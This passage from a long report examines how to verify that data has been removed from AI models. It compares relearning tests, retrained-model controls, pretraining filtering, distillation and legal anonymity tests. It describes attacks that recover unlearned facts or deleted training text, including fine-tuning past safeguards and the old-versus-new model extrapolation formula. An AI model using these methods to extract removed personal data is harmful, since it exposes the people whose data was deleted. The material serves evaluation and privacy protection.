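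### What kind of training brings facts back

Researchers disagree about which training text best restores unlearned facts. *BLUR* (2025) found that training on almost any text restores them a little, and that text on the unlearned topic works best. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the larger sets of text in that comparison were also trained on for more steps. When they used the same number of steps for each set and recorded the best result, related text lost most of its advantage. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

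Yoon and colleagues think the form of the training sentences matters more than their topic for recovering unlearned information. They had a model unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names by training it either on other facts about the same people, such as their birthplaces, or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. Training on the questions consistently recovered more names, and with one unlearning method it recovered all of them. They counted only exact full names, which the model could hardly have guessed. In the unlearned model, training on sentences with a similar form shifts the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten answers would. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the names harder to recover.

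Doshi and Stickland nearly restored the original accuracy by training on unrelated data, but *Beyond Forgetting* found that only relevant data restored it, at least for the methods it tested. Training on biology questions also brought back knowledge about cybersecurity. Since biology questions don't contain answers about cybersecurity, this suggests that the training undid a suppression shared by both subjects.

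### Stored or learned again?

Suppose the model that unlearned the caretaker answers "arthritis" after a tester trains it on a hundred biographies of other school staff. The fact may have been in the weights throughout, or the biographies may have helped the model guess it.

Even when the people are invented, a model can get better at answering questions about them without recovering any memory. Feng and colleagues took Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU dataset of invented authors existed, and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of those authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it had never been trained on anything about them. The questions evidently contain patterns that help a model pick the right option, so a tester could have mistaken this improvement for recovered memory.

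Prompts found by a search program can carry answers too. In one published test, such a prompt was 100 tokens long, and each token came from a list of about 32,000. That gives it room for

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits.

The test had about 1,300 questions with four options each, and the model got 55% of them right. Specifying that many answers takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The prompt could in principle have contained everything the model appeared to remember, and the test can't rule that out.

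Recovering answers by training on the forget set itself is even weaker evidence that the model had retained them, because any model would learn something from that training. *BLADE* (2026) describes an unlearning method that leaves almost no leakage on TOFU but does worse when someone trains the model on the removed answers. The speed of relearning can still be informative if there is a baseline to compare it with.

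The control that settles the question is a model that never trained on the facts. The tester gives it exactly the same extra training as the unlearned model and compares the two. Invented figures show how much depends on it:

| Model | Correct before extra training | Correct after, example A | Correct after, example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Never trained on the facts | 10% | 15% | 75% |

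The unlearned model behaves identically in both examples, but in A most of the recovered knowledge was already in the weights, while in B nearly all of it came from the extra training.

Deeb and Roger ran this check on the birthdays in their dataset. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on some of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so training on some birthdays taught it almost nothing about the others.

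Lee and colleagues trained a small model on English and Korean, and a control only on English. They then adjusted the bilingual model until its output was practically indistinguishable from the control's on both English and Korean text, a closer match than any real unlearning method could be expected to achieve. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Its weights still held something from the earlier Korean training, so even a perfect match in answers to queries would not have shown that the Korean was gone.

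*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes small networks, simple enough to inspect, in which later training on unrelated material moved the weights almost straight back along the path they had taken during erasure. The training seems to have restored suppressed knowledge rather than taught it afresh, though nobody has shown the same in a full-sized language model.

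One control model may not be enough. When Yang and Yeung retrained theirs several times, its scores on individual facts varied noticeably. They also tested it against fixed pass marks for forgetting, for keeping other knowledge, and for returning to the starting point when retaught. It met all of them in only 1 of 45 cases, even though it had never been trained on the removed facts. Pass marks can't certify removal if a model that never learned the facts fails them, so the tester should first check how several retrained models score.

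Nobody will pay to retrain several copies of the largest models just to test one removal. Yang and Yeung propose a cheaper check, which compares the removed facts with similar facts that the model certainly never learned. On a sealed set of test models, the check rejected in all 45 cases the model that still had the facts, and accepted the retrained model in 44. Yang and Yeung regard the check as a way to reject bad candidates, because a model can pass it and still differ from a retrained one.

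### Keeping the data out

If the model never learned a fact, training on other facts can't bring it back. The difficulty is finding the unwanted text among hundreds of millions of documents.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In the strict version of the filter, they discarded every flagged document, 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

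They then trained the filtered models on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering withstood this training far better than any safeguards added afterwards. Earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. But these were modest models, trained only until the unfiltered version could answer half of the WMDP biology questions.

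Removing individual words from training data can be more precise than removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, and filtering had a larger effect on larger models. A developer could use the same method to remove the sentence about the caretaker's illness and keep the rest of the local-history page.

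*DETER* (November 2026) reported a less encouraging result. It measured how much medical text a filtered model needs before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered one. The largest model tested needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. When the developers also trained the model against medical text during pretraining, it needed 2.09 million, still a tiny fraction of its pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tested specific facts instead, which may explain why their results seem to contradict these. A model may soon pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers without learning much of their content. The specific facts matter more to the caretaker.

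Filters miss some unwanted documents and remove some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. The paper proposes steering unwanted knowledge into a chosen part of the weights during training and then deleting that part, which tolerates labelling errors better. Like filtering, this works only if the developer plans for it before training. A filter that misses 2% of documents about viruses may still leave a model with fairly little knowledge of the subject, but one missed copy of the caretaker's page could be enough to preserve her biography.

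Some developers already filter for privacy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates and scrubbing sensitive personal information from all the pretraining text. This helps people whose details the filter detects, but they would still need a test to find out whether it detected theirs.

### Copying what is left into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues found a way to get much of the benefit of retraining without labelling all the training data. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new model with random weights to imitate the unlearned model's output, a process known as distillation. The new model learns from this output, so it has no direct way to acquire knowledge that the unlearned model retains but never outputs.

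In experiments, models trained to imitate an unlearned model relearned the removed ability far more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never had it. The results depended on how well the original unlearning worked, because the new model also copies any trace of the ability that remains in the old model's outputs.

Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the old one:

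starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise.

With α at 0 the model is unchanged, and as α approaches 1 little of the original remains. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These results come from small models made to forget Korean or multiplication. With a two-billion-weight Google model and the WMDP topics, the method slowed relearning, but the model also scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower score to repairing the model with too little text.

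A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one could apply unlearning first at little extra cost. That would make the method practical for removing the caretaker's biography from the next release, although no experiment has yet tested it on a single real person's data.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

Neither filtering nor distillation stops a model from using facts supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well. Adding a safeguard similar to RMU made them fail even with the passage, but no combination of defences withstood a tester who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

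A model that never saw the caretaker's biography can likewise summarise it if someone pastes it into the chat. That summary doesn't show whether the weights hold information about her, so a tester has to keep facts about her out of the prompt.

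## Does the anonymity test transfer to removal?

An extraction test can show that a model still holds someone's data, but not how small the remaining risk has to be or whose abilities count. Data protection law has answers to both questions for anonymous data, if not very precise ones. A developer who wants to borrow them could argue as follows:

1. An anonymity assessment and a removal test both ask what somebody could find out.
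2. Both accept a remaining risk if it is insignificant.
3. No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference together cover everything a model could reveal about a person.
4. So if a model meets these criteria for a person, the developer has removed that person from it.

Regulators already accept part of this, since the Board uses the criteria in its 2024 opinion on AI models to decide whether a model is anonymous. The Board does not say there that an anonymous model has had anyone removed from it.

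### Starting with a record or with a name

Privacy researchers and unlearning researchers both use attacks to see what information they can recover, but they start with different information. The reporters who read the AOL searches had a record and wanted to find out whose it was. Someone checking whether a chatbot can still produce information about the caretaker already knows her name.

The "means reasonably likely to be used" matter only when deciding whether a person is identifiable and, as the EDPB points out, only if nobody has identified that person yet. A user who types the caretaker's name has identified her before the model answers, so the only remaining question is whether the weights hold information that relates to her.

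Many anonymisation techniques hide identities, so they are of little use for certifying removal. For example, k-anonymity hides which row of a dataset belongs to a patient, but a generative model has no rows, and the user has already supplied the name.

The developer could fairly reply that a good test would work in both directions, from name to details and from details to name. Suppose the company had changed the caretaker's name to "Person 12" before training, and the model memorised the page anyway. Asking about her by name would produce nothing. But a neighbour who typed in her birthplace and two of her employers might get the rest of the biography, including the illness, and would know whose it was. A re-identification test could find this leak, which a removal test that used only her name would miss.

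### A small chance of what?

Certified removal allows small differences between models, measured by ε and δ, and the law allows an insignificant likelihood of identification. The main difficulty in applying the legal test to removal is that this likelihood depends on things outside the model. A lesser difficulty is that neither limit has an agreed value.

Suppose anyone with the weights can extract the caretaker's biography in one attempt out of five, and an outsider has one chance in 10,000 of getting the weights. The outsider's chance of extracting the biography in one attempt is then 0.2 × 0.0001, or 0.002%. A regulator might well call that insignificant, even though the biography is still in the weights, unchanged.

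The law is one of these outside factors, because a method of identification normally doesn't count if an effective law forbids it. If a country banned the extraction of personal data from models and enforced the ban, some models there could become anonymous for law-abiding users even though their weights hadn't changed.

A developer can avoid most of this by taking the simplified approach in the draft guidelines, which ignores differences in access, so that the result describes the model rather than its access controls. The comparison between the two kinds of risk is then reasonably sound, but the developer loses the flexibility that made the legal test attractive.

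### Weights have no records

The EDPB counts everything known to relate to a person as part of that person's record, so several photographs of the same person can form one record. A model usually holds no record of the caretaker in this sense, so a model that can output her whole biography may still meet No Record Isolation. If it met the criterion before the developer tried to remove her, meeting it afterwards is no evidence of removal. No Linkage has the same weakness.

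A tester could extract text about a thousand people from the model, arrange it as a table and apply the anonymity criteria to the table. This would catch some problems. But a tester who extracts nothing will have an empty table, which passes, so the result depends on the quality of the extraction.

The draft guidelines handle data without records better, by treating linkage as a kind of inference. Their example is a chart that counts diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows that a particular woman is in the chart, and sees that nearly everyone in her group has the same diagnosis, can infer hers. For a model, the anonymity test depends almost entirely on the No Inference criterion, which is also the one closest to a definition of removal.

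### With and without one person's data

The EDPB would ideally have the assessor trace how a model makes an inference about a person, to check whether the inference depends on the data under test. Nobody can reliably trace an inference through billions of weights, so the draft offers a comparison instead.

Call the original data D, and let A be the process that turns it into the thing under test, which here means training. Let D′ be a copy of D without any data relating to the person. The assessor compares

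A(D) with A(D′).

An inference about the person relies on her data if it works on A(D), the model trained with her data, but not on the model trained without it. If it works equally well on both, it comes from what is generally true of people like her.

Retraining equivalence uses nearly the same reference, a model trained without the forget set. Here are some invented results for the caretaker, from asking each model 100 times what illness she has:

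| Model | Answers of "arthritis" |
|---|---|
| Original | 95 |
| After unlearning | 32 |
| Retrained without any data about her | 30 |

On this question, the original model fails the draft's comparison and the unlearned model passes. An unlearning researcher would also be pleased with 32 against 30. The same control shows whether a language model remembered a fact or relearned it. Privacy regulators and machine-learning researchers seem to have arrived at this control for different reasons.

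The draft's legal comparison can be stricter than retraining equivalence, because D′ leaves out everything that relates to the person, while a forget set contains whatever the developer chose to delete. Suppose a colleague's memoir mentions that arthritis ended the caretaker's career. A model retrained without the local-history page satisfies retraining equivalence for that page, but it could still fail the draft's comparison because the memoir remains in the training data. The draft's comparison is probably closer to what she wants.

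In another respect, the draft's comparison is much weaker than retraining equivalence, because it covers one inference at a time rather than all of the model's behaviour. If the assessor asks only about her illness, a model could pass even though it would fail on her employers. The draft also doesn't say how many times to run the process without her data, although a single retrained model could mislead the assessor in either direction.

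When neither tracing nor comparison is possible, the data holder can try to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge or information about the wider population. The draft's example is a holder who has deleted the original dataset. The draft doesn't say whether a developer who still has the data but can't afford to retrain may also use this method. If so, the developer could compare the chatbot's answers about the caretaker with its answers about similar invented people.

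### A face everyone knows and a style nobody owns

In one of the EDPB's examples, the statement "Green is a popular colour" is anonymous, even though someone could infer from it that a man called Connor likes green. Only the inferred statement is personal data, because the general statement is not about Connor.

By the draft's reasoning, a model can pass even though the public would say the actor is still in it. Suppose the developer finds every picture of him and retrains without them. The new model has still learned about jaws, hairlines and noses from other people's photographs, so a user who describes his features carefully may get a face that any filmgoer recognises. That picture relates to him, but the model passes because it didn't need his data to draw it.

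The draft also excludes inferences that someone could make from general knowledge, but it doesn't define the term. A developer might argue that a film star's face is general knowledge, so even the original model passes. That reading seems wrong, because the draft's test is whether an inference relies on the person's data, and a model trained without pictures of the star would not be able to match his face to his name. Still, it would be odd to adopt a test of removal that could let a developer use a person's fame as a defence.

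Data is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person, and the painter's way of painting harbours is hard to describe as information about anyone. A developer could therefore truthfully certify that the style in the model is anonymous before trying to remove it, and without reaching any of the criteria.

The link between her name and the style is different, because "she paints with a palette knife in greys and browns" is a fact about her. A developer could break that link by making her name have the same effect in a prompt as the word "artist", as some concept-erasure methods do. The model might then hold no personal data about her, but a user who asked for grey harbours painted with a palette knife would get the same pictures as before.

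She could also argue that the style relates to her through its effect, as a taxi's location relates to its driver. For such a link, the EDPB requires a concrete possibility that the processing will lead somebody to treat her differently from other people. Losing commissions to cheap imitations might qualify, but it is a much less clear case than a manager using a taxi's location to monitor the driver's breaks.

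### An anonymous model that her data helped to make

Even for people who fit the criteria better than the actor and the painter do, anonymity does not necessarily imply removal. One reason is that useful anonymous data is supposed to reflect the people it came from. A hospital anonymises records so that researchers can learn from its patients, and the patients' influence remains in the results.

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) describe an extreme case of this in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*. A company trains a model with differential privacy, publishes it and deletes the training data. When people later ask for deletion, the company does nothing, for the reason Guo and colleagues gave, and still satisfies the paper's proposed definition of deletion.

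That is convincing for a single person and a small ε, but less so as more people ask to be removed. The guarantee weakens for a group as it does for repeated records, so ε = 0.1 for one person becomes ε = 10 for a hundred people. This hardly limits the effect of their data, because the model could be up to e^10 (about 22,000) times more likely to behave in a particular way with their data than without it.

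If everyone in the training data asked for deletion, retraining equivalence would require a model no better than one trained on nothing. The differentially private model could stay as it is. Each person would have a meaningful guarantee, but the developer would keep the whole benefit of everyone's data.

Cohen and colleagues concede that this is sometimes unacceptable. A 2021 FTC settlement required the photo app company Everalbum to give up models as well as data. They think differential privacy should not protect a company from such an order, because the order is meant to stop it from profiting from data it should never have had. But they reject Thudi and colleagues' objection to definitions that a company can satisfy by doing nothing. Cohen and colleagues seem right, as long as the company can do nothing because of a guarantee that was in place before anyone asked for removal.

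### A removed person whom the old model exposes

Removal doesn't guarantee anonymity either. A developer can remove someone's data perfectly and still leave that person less anonymous than before, if an outsider kept the old model.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, showed this for classifiers, programs that sort records into categories. The attacker has a person's record and wants to know whether the developer deleted it. They submit the record to the old and new versions of the classifier and compare the probabilities each assigns to the categories. They then use a second classifier, trained on their own imitation models, to predict from the difference whether the record was deleted.

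Membership inference attacks are often scored by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. On one model that had barely memorised anything, an ordinary attack on the version from before the deletion scored about 0.5. An attack that used the versions from before and after scored 0.89. In 85% of cases, having both versions made the attacker more confident of the right answer. The people whose data the model had originally protected best stood to lose the most privacy by asking for deletion. Chen and colleagues could block the attack by showing users only the chosen category, without its probability, or by training with differential privacy.

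Membership inference tests whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, tried to recover the deleted data itself from image classifiers. If unlearning consists of one small adjustment to the weights, subtracting the new weights from the old ones reveals roughly how the deleted picture had shifted them. A program can then search for a picture that would shift them in the same direction. After this kind of approximate unlearning, the search often produced recognisable animals and vehicles.

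Full retraining made the pictures much harder to recover, because random variation between training runs hid the effect of a single example. Some recovered pictures were still recognisable when the training set had only 4 to 16 pictures. Any realistic generative model trains on far more, so the result is mainly a warning to people who fine-tune on very little data.

Language models turn out to be more exposed. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned a downloaded model on a set of texts, then went back to the same starting point and fine-tuned it again without a tenth of them. The new version had never seen the removed texts during fine-tuning. Their attack takes the new version's predictions and exaggerates whatever the old one did differently:

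log q = log p(new) + w × (log p(old) − log p(new))

Here p is the probability that each version gives to a possible next word, q is the attacker's score for that word, and w is usually between 1 and 2. With w = 2, q is p(old)² / p(new).

Suppose the old model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.4 and "arthritis" 0.2 after some words about the caretaker, so it would normally write "asthma". After retraining, "asthma" stays at 0.4 and "arthritis" drops to 0.05. The scores are 0.4² / 0.4 = 0.4 for "asthma" and 0.2² / 0.05 = 0.8 for "arthritis". The attacker therefore picks "arthritis", the right illness, even though "asthma" is more probable under both models. To avoid nonsense, the attack considers only words that are at least slightly probable under the old model.

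The table gives the percentage of removed passages that the attack completed exactly. For the news articles, the attacker had the first half of each passage. The patient notes were synthetic, and the attacker knew details such as the patient's name, date of birth and date of visit.

| Removed text | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
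| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Synthetic patient notes | 0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |

Most of the damage in the Llama row comes from the old version, which the attacker could have used anyway. The attack also improved less on models that had memorised their data thoroughly. But for the patient notes, the removal itself raised the number of exact matches by half. Wu and colleagues removed the data only from fine-tuning, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a large model retrained from scratch. Two complete training runs might differ in so many random ways that the signal would be harder to find, as it was with the pictures.

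They also tested defences. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed reduced the leak only slightly. Adding enough noise during training reduced the leak to about the level of the old version alone, but the model then retained hardly any of the texts it was supposed to keep.

The draft guidelines support opposite conclusions in a case like this. They allow an assessor to combine the data under test with any additional information that someone could realistically obtain, which includes an old model on thousands of hard drives. They also warn that the absence of a value can reveal something. On this reading, the new model fails No Inference for anyone who has the old one. But it passes under the with-and-without comparison. The developer made the new model without the patient's data, so leaving that data out again changes nothing, and by this test no inference relies on it.

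It would make more sense to count the leak that comes from comparing the old and new models. A patient whose data leaks this way doesn't care that the new model reveals nothing on its own. Regulators who want to verify removal by comparing the two models need the same pair that an attacker would want, and should keep both secure.

### Anonymous for people who can't open the file

A model can be anonymous for one person and not for another, depending on what each can access. No definition of removal allows this. The EDPB says that if a company properly restricts access to an internal report, No Inference fails only for the people who can read it. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's weights when only some people can access them. The CNIL already accepts that a service can be anonymous for its users while the model behind it isn't.

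Hu and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers show how much access can matter. People with the model's weights from before and after the deletion could reconstruct some of the deleted pictures, while people who could only submit queries learned at most which category the pictures belonged to. The second group created ten artificial pictures for each of ten categories, all of which the old model classified with near certainty, and checked which category lost the most confidence in the new model. After full retraining without a whole category, this method identified the right one for nine of the ten categories. When the developer had removed only a tenth of a category, about five pictures, it was right for three.

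A developer could make the caretaker's data anonymous to chatbot users by adding a filter and guarding the weights, then undo this in an afternoon by publishing the weights. A claim that she has been removed from the model should stay true no matter who has the weights. The developer's best reply is to require that the data be anonymous to everyone, including the developer. That solves the problem, but it gives up the option of judging anonymity from one party's point of view, which *EDPS v SRB* made so useful to companies.

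### Whether anonymising data counts as erasing it

A developer may not care about this if the law treats anonymisation as erasure. The best legal support for that view is an Austrian decision of 5 December 2018, summarised in *Datenschutzbericht 2018*, the annual report of Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde.

A man asked a company to delete everything it held about him. The company deleted some of the data and removed only the link to him from the rest. He complained to the data protection authority that actual deletion should take priority. The authority held that the company could choose the means of erasure, and that anonymisation is in principle one of them, because the GDPR doesn't apply to data with no connection to a person. But it set a strict condition that neither the company nor anyone else could restore the connection without disproportionate effort. The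 authority rejected the complaint because the company had provided screenshots of its system and explained the process clearly, and the decision became final.

According to Wolf Theiss' *Austrian GDPR-tracker*, the company had overwritten his name and address with "Max Mustermann", the German equivalent of John Doe, and kept his sex and date of birth. If birthdays were evenly spread, about 150 people in Austria would share those two facts, so they don't identify him nationally, but they might well be unique among the customers of a small firm. An assessor using the 2026 draft would want to know what else the row contained and who could recognise him from it.

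Datenrecht.ch, a website on Swiss and European data law, argues for the same conclusion. A company may obtain data that is anonymous in its hands without following data protection rules, so it would be contradictory to forbid the company to produce the same data by anonymising what it already has. This is persuasive for a customer table, but applying it to a model assumes that the weights are anonymous in the developer's own hands, which is the hardest part to establish.

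The Austrian condition has the same effect. A filter can't satisfy it, because the company that installed the filter can easily switch it off. Keeping the data from a chatbot's users isn't enough either, because the condition also covers the company's own engineers. Proving removal would also be a problem. A screenshot can show that a name has gone from a customer database, but a developer has no comparable evidence that it has gone from a model with a few billion weights.

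The two ideas also differ in how they treat later advances in technology. Under the Austrian decision, an erasure remains sufficient even if new technology later makes it possible to reconstruct the data, according to Fox Rothschild's *Austrian Data Protection Authority Weighs In On Erasure By Anonimization*. Under the draft guidelines, anonymous data becomes personal again once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant. Both could be right, since a company that properly erased the caretaker's data in 2026 would have met her request. If a new attack recovered her biography in 2028, the company would again hold personal data about her, and she could make another request.

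One national decision about a customer database doesn't establish that anonymising a model counts as erasure, and the EDPB's draft doesn't address duties of erasure. The Leiden Law Blog considers it debatable whether approximate unlearning would meet the standard of complete and permanent erasure that some privacy laws envisage. A developer can therefore reasonably argue to a regulator that an anonymous model amounts to an erased record, and can cite some precedent in Austria, but no settled rule.

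### Keeping a secret or taking back control

Part of the confusion arises because "deletion" can mean two things, which Cohen and colleagues call confidentiality and control. They compare four formal accounts of what a company must do after a person asks for deletion.

| Account | What must be true afterwards | A public noticeboard | A published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Nobody can tell that Alice ever took part | Impossible, because others have read her posts | Possible with differential privacy |
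| Simulatable deletion | The company keeps nothing about her that others haven't already seen | The company may keep any post known to have been read | The company may keep the model unchanged |
| Machine unlearning | The model matches one trained without her | Doesn't apply | The model must change after enough requests |
| Control | The company's data can be explained without her, given what others did | The company deletes her posts, but copies by others may stay | A differentially private model may stay unchanged |

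The confidentiality account, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2020, is so strict that it rules out noticeboards, because messages posted on them are public. Simulatable deletion, which Godin and Lamontagne proposed in 2021, is far too lenient for models. A developer who had published weights containing the actor's face could keep them by arguing that everything they might reveal was already public.

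Cohen and colleagues prefer control, which they define by comparing two histories. In the real one, the company deals with Alice and everybody else until she asks for deletion and the company acts on her request. In the imaginary one, Alice never appears, but everybody else sends the company the same messages. The company passes if some set of random choices would have led it to the same final state in the imaginary history, and if those choices look like ordinary chance, within limits set by ε and δ.

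Other people's messages stay the same, so any copies in them stay too. If Bob reposted Alice's message, the company may keep Bob's post. This is a problem for the actor, because users of the old model have posted thousands of pictures of him online. If the developer later trains a new model on those pictures, they count as other people's contributions, so that model can learn his face again without the developer breaking the rule.

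Anonymity is about confidentiality, so its test suits requests to keep something secret. The caretaker wants to stop strangers from learning about her illness, so it makes sense to test whether anyone can infer it from the model. The actor has no secret to protect, since his face has been on billboards for years, but he wants a say in what a company does with his likeness. The painter, who sells her pictures to anyone who likes them, is in much the same position, and a test of what people can find out will not measure what either of them has lost.

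The caretaker might want control as well. If she objects to a company profiting from her life story, a perfectly anonymous model trained on it won't satisfy her. The company can't tell from the words "please delete my data" which of the two she means, so it would have to ask.

Anonymity law takes account of effort, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge none of the formal accounts measures. The right to be forgotten, which the EU's Court of Justice created in the *Google Spain* case, lets people have certain results removed from searches, but Google removes them only from searches for the person's name. Anyone who searches in another way or knows where to look can still find the page. Existing definitions of deletion can't express a middle position like this, in which a casual user finds nothing and a determined one might. The legal test for anonymity was designed to deal with such differences,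 and it considers cost, time, skill and access.

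## What a certificate of removal would have to state

A person who asks a company to delete her data may want secrecy or control, so a company that issues a certificate of removal would have to state which one it has given her, which model it changed, how the removal was checked, and how long the certificate holds. No standard form for such a certificate exists. Grasshoff and colleagues reviewed the legal and technical literature in 2026 and found no standard way even to verify unlearning. Statistical offices and hospitals have documented anonymity assessments for decades, and companies can borrow parts of their practice.

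### What the company removed, and from which file

A hospital that publishes an anonymised table can list its columns and explain what it did to each. For the caretaker, the nearest equivalent is to list the local-history page, every copy the company found, and any other passage about her. The company should also describe how it searched, because one missed copy could leave her biography in the model.

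To certify that an actor has been removed from a model, the developer needs a list of pictures and a rule for recognising him. The rule has to specify the face-recognition program, the score that counts as a match, and whether a cartoon of him counts. These choices can decide the result. In one test that restored Picasso's style, the success rate was 14% under one rule and 74% under another.

A certificate that gives too much detail can disclose the information that was removed. If the company announced that it had removed the caretaker's arthritis from its chatbot, it would reveal her illness. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) limits what it publishes about its census protections for a similar reason. Before publishing the 2021 tables, it swapped the locations of 7–10% of households with those of similar households, so that nobody could be sure an unusual entry was real. Its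 *Protecting personal data in Census 2021 results* (2023) gives that range but not the exact criteria for choosing households, because they might help intruders undo the protection. The company could likewise publish the caretaker's certificate under a reference number and give the full description only to her and the regulator.

The certificate should identify the model by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's file that in practice changes if even one weight does. A product name is not enough, because companies often update models without renaming them. The developer should give a hash for each format it releases and test the model in each format, because rounding the weights of one unlearned model brought back most of the knowledge that had seemed to be removed. If the claim concerns a chat service, the company must also record the service's filters and whether the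 chatbot can search the web.

Some models keep learning from new data and never reach a final version, so the company can certify only a snapshot. If the company removes somebody else next month, it also can't simply copy the caretaker's certificate to the new version. Marino and colleagues cite research in which unlearning some examples exposed information about others that the developer had kept.

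### Which claim the company makes

The anonymity criteria don't settle what "removed" means, so the company has to choose a narrower claim that it can support.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could undermine it later |
|---|---|---|
| We trained this version without these documents | Audited training records | Someone finds a copy the company missed |
| This version is close to one retrained without them | A proof, its ε and δ, and an audit of the procedure | An error in the proof or its assumptions |
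| Testers could not recover this information by these methods | Full test records, with controls | A better method |
| Our service does not disclose this information | Tests of the whole service | A better method, or a change to the model or filters |

The first claim is the only one in the table that a better attack can't disprove, because it concerns what the company did rather than what the model can do. Marino and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for methods that change the model's weights, so a company that had only added a filter could make the fourth claim but couldn't call the result unlearning.

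### Who might try, and with what

The UK's motivated intruder test describes the kind of person an organisation should worry about. A certificate of removal would have to specify the attacker's resources in more detail, because small differences in them can completely change the result.

Elliot, Mackey and colleagues (2016), in *End User Licence to Open Government Data?*, simulated attacks on two ONS surveys to test whether the data could safely be made public. They took 50 respondents from each survey and assumed the attacker knew these people had taken part and where they lived. For the first survey, the attacker also had their names. The researchers spent about half a day per person searching the web.

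In the first survey, they correctly matched 6 of the 50 people to their records. When they added data bought from a marketing company, whose minimum order was £1,200, they matched 14. In the second survey, they correctly matched only 2 at first, then 18 after using an area code that anyone who knew how could derive from a postcode. An official who had seen only the result without the area code could have truthfully reported 2 matches in 50 and released data that exposed many more people.

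For a model, the certificate should state how many queries the testers made, how much computing they used for further training, and whether they had the weights, an older version of the model, or photographs of the person. "A skilled attacker" is too vague a description, because an attacker who can only enter prompts tests something different from one who can train the model further on a rented processor.

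### Lessons from intruder tests

Statistical offices sometimes ask people to try to identify individuals in their data before publication. The practice gained support in the UK after a dispute over abortion statistics. The Department of Health had refused to give the campaign group ProLife Alliance any counts below ten because they might identify someone. In 2011, the High Court decided that the figures were not personal data. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) explains that the department lost largely because it had no practical evidence that the figures could identify anyone.

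The ONS therefore tested its 2011 census tables with 18 volunteers, nearly all of them its own staff, because the unpublished data required security clearance. Each volunteer got tables about their own area on one laptop, an internet connection on another, and up to £50 for paid websites. They had about three and a half hours to identify people in the tables and had to say how confident they were in each claim. ONS staff then checked the claims against the scanned census forms.

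The volunteers made more than 50 claims:

| Volunteer's confidence | Share of claims that proved right |
|---|---|
| 80–100% | 47% |
| 60–79% | 67% |
| 40–59% | 38% |
| 20–39% | 11% |
| Below 20% | None |

About 45% of all claims were correct. Volunteers were right more often about themselves and their families (61%) than about neighbours (36%), and some failed to find themselves. The only claim based on linking the tables to someone found online was wrong.

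The ONS's policy required "sufficient uncertainty", which Tudor and colleagues took to mean, at minimum, that most claims should be wrong. The tables passed narrowly, and would have failed if judged only on the claims made with 60–79% confidence. Tudor and colleagues warn that the numbers in each confidence band were small, and they withheld the exact counts to protect confidentiality. The ONS used the results to decide which tables to re-examine.

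It ran another intruder test for the 2021 census. *Disclosure Control for Census 2021* (2023), a set of slides from the UK Data Service, reports that most intruders failed but that detailed categories in small areas were risky. The slides don't give the number of intruders. Under current UK guidance, the Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), volunteers have a fixed time limit, and if they correctly identify people and learn something new about them, the data needs more protection. A senior statistician usually signs off the method.

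These tests take a lot of work. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) mentions one in which gathering information on 100 people took about three person-months. It recommends full tests only for new kinds of data, but removing a person from a generative model would surely qualify for one.

An AI company could copy much of this. It could ask the caretaker's former colleagues to question the chatbot for an afternoon, record how sure they were of each answer, and have someone with the original page check the results. Volunteers from outside the company would be more convincing than its own staff.

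But it couldn't copy the pass mark. The census tables could contain many true facts about real people as long as intruders couldn't reliably tell them from false ones. If a chatbot gave the caretaker's real biography in 45% of its answers and an invented one in the rest, a user might not know which to believe, but the company could hardly certify that it had removed the real one.

### What 300 failures prove

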